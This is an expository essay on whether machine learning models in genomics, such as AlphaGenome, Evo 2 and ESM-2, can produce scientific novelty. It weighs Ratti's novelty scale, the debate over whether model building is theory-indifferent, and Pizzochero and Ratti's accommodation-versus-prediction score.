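AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, covers far more of the genome. Žiga Avsec and colleagues introduced it in *AlphaGenome* (2025). It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts what laboratory instruments would record along the sequence, including how much RNA cells make from each part, how they cut and rejoin that RNA, which stretches of DNA are open to other molecules, and where certain proteins bind. Avsec and colleagues trained it on thousands of such recordings from human and mouse cells. To estimate a mutation's effect, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the outputs.

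Avsec and colleagues tested the model against recordings from parts of the genome they had held back, and against variants whose effects other researchers had already measured. It matched or beat the best earlier models on nearly all of 26 tests involving variants. In one example, the model predicted that mutations found near the gene TAL1 in patients with a form of leukaemia switch the gene on by creating a binding site for a protein called MYB. Biologists had already established that mechanism, so the example is a useful test but falls below N1 on Ratti's scale. If the model predicted an unknown mechanism of this kind and an experiment confirmed it, that would be N1. The gradings of this model and of Evo 2 below are this report's application of Ratti's scale, not claims by the developers.

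Part of Ratti's argument about labels still holds. Biologists chose what to measure and built the instruments, even though no one decided the right answer for each stretch of DNA. AlphaGenome's outputs therefore fall into existing categories, and it cannot directly predict a kind of activity that no one has designed a test for.

His argument against N2 is less convincing here. An instrument can record something that accepted biological models rule out, and a machine learning model trained on the recordings can learn to predict it. If AlphaGenome predicted that a supposedly inactive stretch of DNA controlled a gene, biologists could delete the stretch and measure the gene's activity. They would have to trust their account of how the instrument works, but not assume that the accepted model of the gene was right.

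### Evo 2 and training without labels

Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences alone. Garyk Brixi, Matthew Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on about nine trillion letters from organisms as different as bacteria, plants and animals. Its task was to predict each letter from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole sequence,

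*p*(*x*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

and researchers can score a mutation by the change it makes:

score = log *p*(mutated sequence) − log *p*(original sequence).

A very negative score means that the mutated sequence is unlike the DNA that evolution has preserved, which often indicates a harmful mutation. Brixi and colleagues tested this on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Other researchers had already measured how thousands of single-letter changes affect the gene's function. The scores separated the damaging changes from the harmless ones well, although no one had trained the model to do this. Finding more harmful mutations in a known gene is below N1 on Ratti's scale.

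The researchers also examined what Evo 2 had learned, using a second network to break the model's internal activity into features that each respond to certain sequences. They then compared these features with existing genome annotations. Some features matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others matched protein-binding sites or elements of protein structure. One responded to viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as part of their CRISPR immune system. Evo 2 had learned all these regularities without labels, but biologists already had concepts for them.

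Evo 2 can also generate new DNA, including sequences as long as a small bacterial genome. Brixi and colleagues checked these mainly with other software that looks for plausible genes and proteins. Such a sequence may be new in the ordinary sense, but it has no obvious place among N1, N2 and N3 because it is not a model of how anything works.

Because Evo 2 is self-supervised, Ratti's argument that labels fix the possible answers does not apply to it. Domain theory still affected the training data, since the developers concentrated on DNA in and around known genes in the first stage of training. This matters for Ratti's later view that researchers can build machine learning models largely without reference to domain theory. His argument about interpretation applies more clearly, because comparing the model's features with existing annotations can only reveal biological features that biologists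 have already annotated.

Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss an account of understanding as compression. In this account, someone understands a subject better if they can generate more information about it from less stored information. Evo 2 does well by this standard, since it captures regularities from trillions of DNA letters in a much smaller set of numbers. But biologists don't gain that understanding just by having access to the numbers, which is what worries Boge.

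Features that match no annotation would be the most interesting for Ratti's argument. They could be noise, errors in the data or undescribed biology. A biologist could study such a feature before having a concept for it, by collecting the sequences that activate it, altering them in living cells and observing what changes. The biologist would still need existing concepts to describe the cells and the experiment.

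Biologists discovered microRNAs in a similar way. Gross recounts that researchers in the late 1980s could not explain a mutant worm with the usual model of gene regulation. They found that the gene responsible made a short RNA and no protein, and that this RNA partly matched sequences in another gene. Biologists learned only later that such molecules regulate genes throughout the animal world. The discovery did not involve machine learning, but it shows that biologists can start with an anomaly described in familiar terms and end up identifying a new kind of regulator. An unexplained feature in Evo 2 could start the same process, and would count towards N3 if it led biologists to change the concepts they use.

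## Ratti's later account of theory and novelty, 2024 to 2026

Ratti's 2020 argument concerns what biologists do before and after training, when they label the data, interpret the output and decide whether to believe it. He later worked with Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini on training itself, in which an algorithm fits a model to the data. If training doesn't depend on domain theory, a model could contain something new even though biologists chose its labels and interpret its results.

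### From "relatively independent" to "mostly indifferent"

In a draft from September 2024, Termine and colleagues wrote that building a machine learning model "can be relatively independent" of domain theory, but that scientists still need theory to use the model. They said they weren't claiming that modellers always, or even often, work without domain theory. They thought it too simple to call machine learning either theory-free or inevitably theory-laden.

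By August 2025, Termine and colleagues were making a stronger claim. They now opposed what they called the blanket view, that every scientific activity requires a commitment to domain theory. They argued that building a model is "mostly indifferent" to domain theory, and that building accurate models without any reference to it is "the common practice". They said little about how models are used, because they largely agreed with the existing literature on that, including Ratti's 2020 paper. They also listed that paper as an example of the blanket view, although the only claim they took from it was that biologists need domain theory to interpret a model.

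They call an activity theory-indifferent when nobody has to refer to domain theory to carry it out, though modellers may still choose to. A step that no one could complete without biology would therefore refute the claim, but a single model that relies heavily on theory would not.

Termine and colleagues compare machine learning models with phenomenological models, which fit a phenomenon without being derived from a theory of it. Physicists might, for example, choose a convenient mathematical curve for data on cosmic ray showers and adjust its parameters until it fits. Modelers who work this way start from measurements, put them in a convenient mathematical form, adjust the model to improve its fit rather than on theoretical grounds, and use it to predict rather than explain. Termine and colleagues find the same four characteristics in machine learning.

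They contrast this with a standard model of epidemics. One of its equations is

d*I*/d*t* = *βSI*/*N* − *γI*,

where *I* is the number of infected people, *S* the number who can still catch the disease, *N* the population, and *β* and *γ* the rates of infection and removal. To write this down, epidemiologists must already have views about how a disease spreads and who is immune. Data only help them estimate the two rates. A neural network learns by repeating a rule such as

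*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where *w* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *L* for its error on the training data and *η* for the size of each step. The rule is the same whether the model predicts cancer risk or someone's income.

Modellers also make design choices before training, but Termine and colleagues think the format of the data can determine these. Someone who has built a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it on knee scans to detect arthritis without learning anything about knees. Termine and colleagues measure success here by accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. They leave open whether domain theory would make models more reliable on data from other distributions, as some machine learning researchers believe.

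### Features and labels

Researchers used to bring domain theory into a model through their choice of input features. To predict a psychiatric disorder from brain scans, they would measure properties they already thought relevant, such as the thickness of the cortex. A convolutional network instead learns its own features from the pixels, by passing small numerical filters over the image. Termine and colleagues see this as part of a trend towards theory-indifference.

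Labels are harder to fit into this account. Biological databases classify data in biologists' terms, so a model trained on them inherits biological concepts. Termine and colleagues call this "asymptomatic" theory-infection, because the concepts play no part in setting the model's parameters. They also treat data collection as a step that comes before model building, since different specialists usually collect the data and one data set can train many models.

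This division of labour is real, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. For a supervised model with squared error,

*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) − *y*ᵢ)²,

and the labels *y*ᵢ come from biologists or their instruments. If biologists reclassified half the harmful mutations as neutral, the same rule would produce a different model. The procedure is indifferent to biology, but its result isn't. In the abstract of the published article, Termine and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains theory-laden "in a weak sense".

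### Andrews on the necessity of theory

Andrews (2023), in *The Devil in the Data*, had already called the use of machine learning in science "necessarily theory-laden". In the 2025 version, Andrews argues that learning from examples is a form of induction and that observations alone never justify a generalisation. Even treating several observations as instances of one phenomenon requires a concept of that phenomenon.

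Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does better than the others on average across all possible problems. Suppose a laboratory has three unlabelled mutations, each either harmful or neutral, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them. If all eight are equally likely whatever the training data, every algorithm will get 1.5 right on average, the same as tossing a coin. An algorithm can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others and its built-in assumptions favour those.

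The theorems rule out learning without assumptions, but the assumptions needn't come from biology. The assumption that similar sequences tend to have similar effects might be enough, and a modeller could check it on held-out data without knowing why it holds. Termine and colleagues accept that algorithms come with assumptions of this general kind, so the theorems don't refute their view.

Andrews's main example of success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers gave it alignments of related proteins, because parts that change together during evolution are often in contact. They also penalised predictions that violated the known geometry of chemical bonds. Termine and colleagues agree that AlphaFold's design contains a lot of domain theory, but reply that other accurate models do without it. They also object that Andrews moves between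 saying that machine learning must use theory and saying that it should. AlphaFold is better evidence that machine learning should use theory than that it must.

Andrews's example of failure bears more directly on novelty in genomics. Researchers who measure RNA in individual cells often compress thousands of measurements per cell into a two-dimensional picture, then interpret the clusters in it as meaningful groups of cells. The computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried this procedure on data with a known shape. The picture obscured the shape and showed groups that weren't in the data. Biologists therefore have good reason to be suspicious of an unexpected cluster, which could be an artefact. But Chari and Pachter used a mathematical test to expose the problem, so biologists don't have to rely only on accepted biology to guard against such errors.

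Andrews, like Termine and colleagues, agrees that theory shapes the data and the use of the results. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether choosing the problem and the data counts as building the model.

### Accommodation and prediction

In November 2026 Michele Pizzochero, a physicist at the University of Bath, and Ratti asked what a model's successes show if it depends so heavily on its training data. They start from philosophers' distinction between accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. Successful prediction is often considered stronger evidence for a theory than accommodation.

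Pizzochero and Ratti apply this to machine learning by treating training as the selection of one model from all those the system's design allows. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise. By this definition, a correct answer about an image that was not in the training data looks like a prediction.

They reject that conclusion because training selects a model for the patterns in its data rather than for individual inputs. They take the idea of a real pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every data point. A new image from the same source as the training images has the same patterns, so a correct answer about it is pure accommodation. An image from a different source shares only some of them, so a correct answer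 is partly accommodation and partly prediction, and if it shared none, a correct answer would be luck.

Their prediction score estimates where an output falls between these extremes. Let *z*(*x*) be the network's internal representation of input *x*, scaled to length 1, and let *x*⁽¹⁾, …, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ be the *k* training inputs with the closest representations. Then

*S*(*x*) = (1/√2) · (1/*k*) Σⱼ ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*⁽ʲ⁾)‖.

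A score of 0 means that the network represents the input exactly as it represents the nearest training inputs, and a score of 1 means that the representations are at right angles. With a single neighbour, a score of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees and 0.19 to about 15.

### Two hospitals and 300 proteins

Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network on small image patches from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They then tested it on held-out slides from that hospital and on 34,904 patches from another hospital that stained its slides differently. Over five training runs, the average AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

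Pizzochero and Ratti calculated *S* for one of these networks. With *k* = 10, the median for patches from the second hospital was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. Its confidence in correct answers also tended to fall as *S* rose. They conclude that the network's successes are mostly accommodations, and that it is least reliable where an output would be closest to a prediction. This relation is partly expected because the network's final layer computes the answer directly from the representation used to calculate *S*. Patches that fall between the two classes will tend to be both far from the training examples and hard to classify.

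The scores barely differ between the hospitals. For correct answers, the median was 0.10 at both with *k* = 1, and 0.18 at the first and 0.19 at the second with *k* = 1,000. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the successes at the second hospital are accommodations. But the similarity also raises a doubt about the score. By their definitions, correct answers at the first hospital are nearly pure accommodations and those at the second are mixed, yet *S* is almost the same. The network may have learned to ignore the staining, in which case *S* measures how familiar an input is to the network rather than how many of its patterns are new. In genomics, a mutation that caused cancer in an unknown way could get a low score because the network had discarded what was unusual about it.

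Pizzochero and Ratti then tested ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters. Meta trained it to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up proteins, in sequences dating from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins added to a database in 2026 and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. ESM-2 filled in 5,583 positions correctly, and with *k* = 10 the median *S* for these was 0.17. They compared the proteins with a sample of 10,000 older sequences because the full training set was too large, but using all of it could only have lowered the scores.

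This suggests that proteins new to a database are often familiar to a model, which is plausible because most new entries are related to old ones. The test is less informative about individual answers because Pizzochero and Ratti calculated *S* for whole proteins, so right and wrong answers within the same protein have the same score. They also don't report scores for deliberately unusual sequences, which would help show whether 0.17 is low for this model.

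### Novelty by supply, rivalry and improvement

Pizzochero and Ratti don't conclude that machine learning produces nothing new. They locate its novelty in the mapping from inputs to outputs, and consider a mapping more novel the more it comes from fitting data and the less from reasoning with background knowledge. They distinguish three kinds, from strongest to weakest:

- **Novelty by supply:** the field has no theory connecting the inputs to the outputs, and the model provides a mapping.
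- **Novelty by rivalry:** the field has a theory, but the model connects inputs to outputs through different patterns.
- **Novelty by improvement:** the field has a theory that makes the connection, but the model does so more reliably.

A model can show more than one kind of novelty. The hospital network may recognise cancer in tissue from patterns in the pixels that differ from pathologists' existing criteria, which would be novelty by rivalry. If it also proved more accurate than pathologists, which Pizzochero and Ratti didn't test, that would be novelty by improvement.

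This account relies on theory-indifference, the claim that model building is largely independent of domain knowledge. They cite Ratti, Ladyman and Termine's book *The Modelling Structure of AI-Based Science* (2026), which treats the relation between the two as a main subject. They use the same claim to explain why general relativity could make real predictions: Einstein selected it partly on physical principles that didn't come from the data, whereas the constraints on a machine learning model are generic. AlphaFold is an awkward case because some of its constraints came from chemistry. By this reasoning, its outputs should be somewhat more like predictions and its mapping somewhat less novel.

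### One classifier on both lists

Pizzochero and Ratti don't cite the 2020 paper or relate their list to N1, N2 and N3, so any comparison is an inference from the definitions. An example in the 2024 draft allows such a comparison. In 2011 Emidio Capriotti and Russ Altman trained a classifier to separate cancer-causing changes in proteins from neutral ones. As Termine and colleagues describe it, the model takes 51 numbers about each change and its surroundings. Capriotti and Altman also checked which standard biological terms were associated with the cancer-causing changes, and terms such as "growth" scored highly, in line with earlier experiments.

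Biologists already had theories about how some protein changes cause cancer, and the classifier produces its results in a different way. It therefore shows novelty by rivalry, and perhaps improvement, on the 2026 list. Where it belongs on the 2020 list depends on what biologists do with it. The last two outcomes in this table are hypothetical.

| Outcome | 2020 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds more cancer-causing changes of a known kind | Below N1 | Rivalry, perhaps improvement |
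| Biologists follow up one result and add a model of how that change causes cancer | N1 | The same |
| The follow-up leads them to revise an accepted model | N2 | The same |

The 2020 list measures how much a field's theory changes, while the 2026 list measures how little the mapping depends on that theory, so the two can rank models in opposite orders. Much of the design of the microRNA network that Gross discusses came from known biology, which makes it less novel on the 2026 list, but it helped biologists add models at the level of N1. A network that learned to recognise harmful mutations from raw sequence could be more novel on the 2026 list without changing any biological model.

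### Whether the two views conflict

Ratti's later account mostly doesn't conflict with his earlier one, because the two concern different stages of research and he hasn't dropped his earlier view of interpretation. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a January 2026 chapter on how far scientists can control machine learning, Ratti describes the human perspective in science as specific to each discipline, including its background knowledge and its view of what exists. For molecular biology, he refers readers to one of his 2020 papers.

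The same chapter suggests why a new mapping may not lead to new theory. Features that a network constructs are harder to trace than those scientists choose, and may not match any concept in the field. Ratti's earlier view was that biologists can't turn a large model into a mechanism. He therefore argues that machine learning steers them towards goals such as classifying tumours, where they can still check results against clinical and laboratory measurements. If he is right, the models that draw least on domain theory will often be the hardest to learn biology from, and a high place on the 2026 list could make N1 less likely.

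On N2, however, the later work challenges the 2020 argument, in which biologists judge odd outputs by the models they already accept. Pizzochero and Ratti now recommend testing whether a model stays accurate when the source of the data changes. They don't apply this test to revisions of biological theory, but biologists could. If a classifier kept identifying an unexpected group of mutations as harmful in data from other laboratories, and experiments confirmed the harm, biologists would have reason to trust the classifier independently of the disease model it contradicted.
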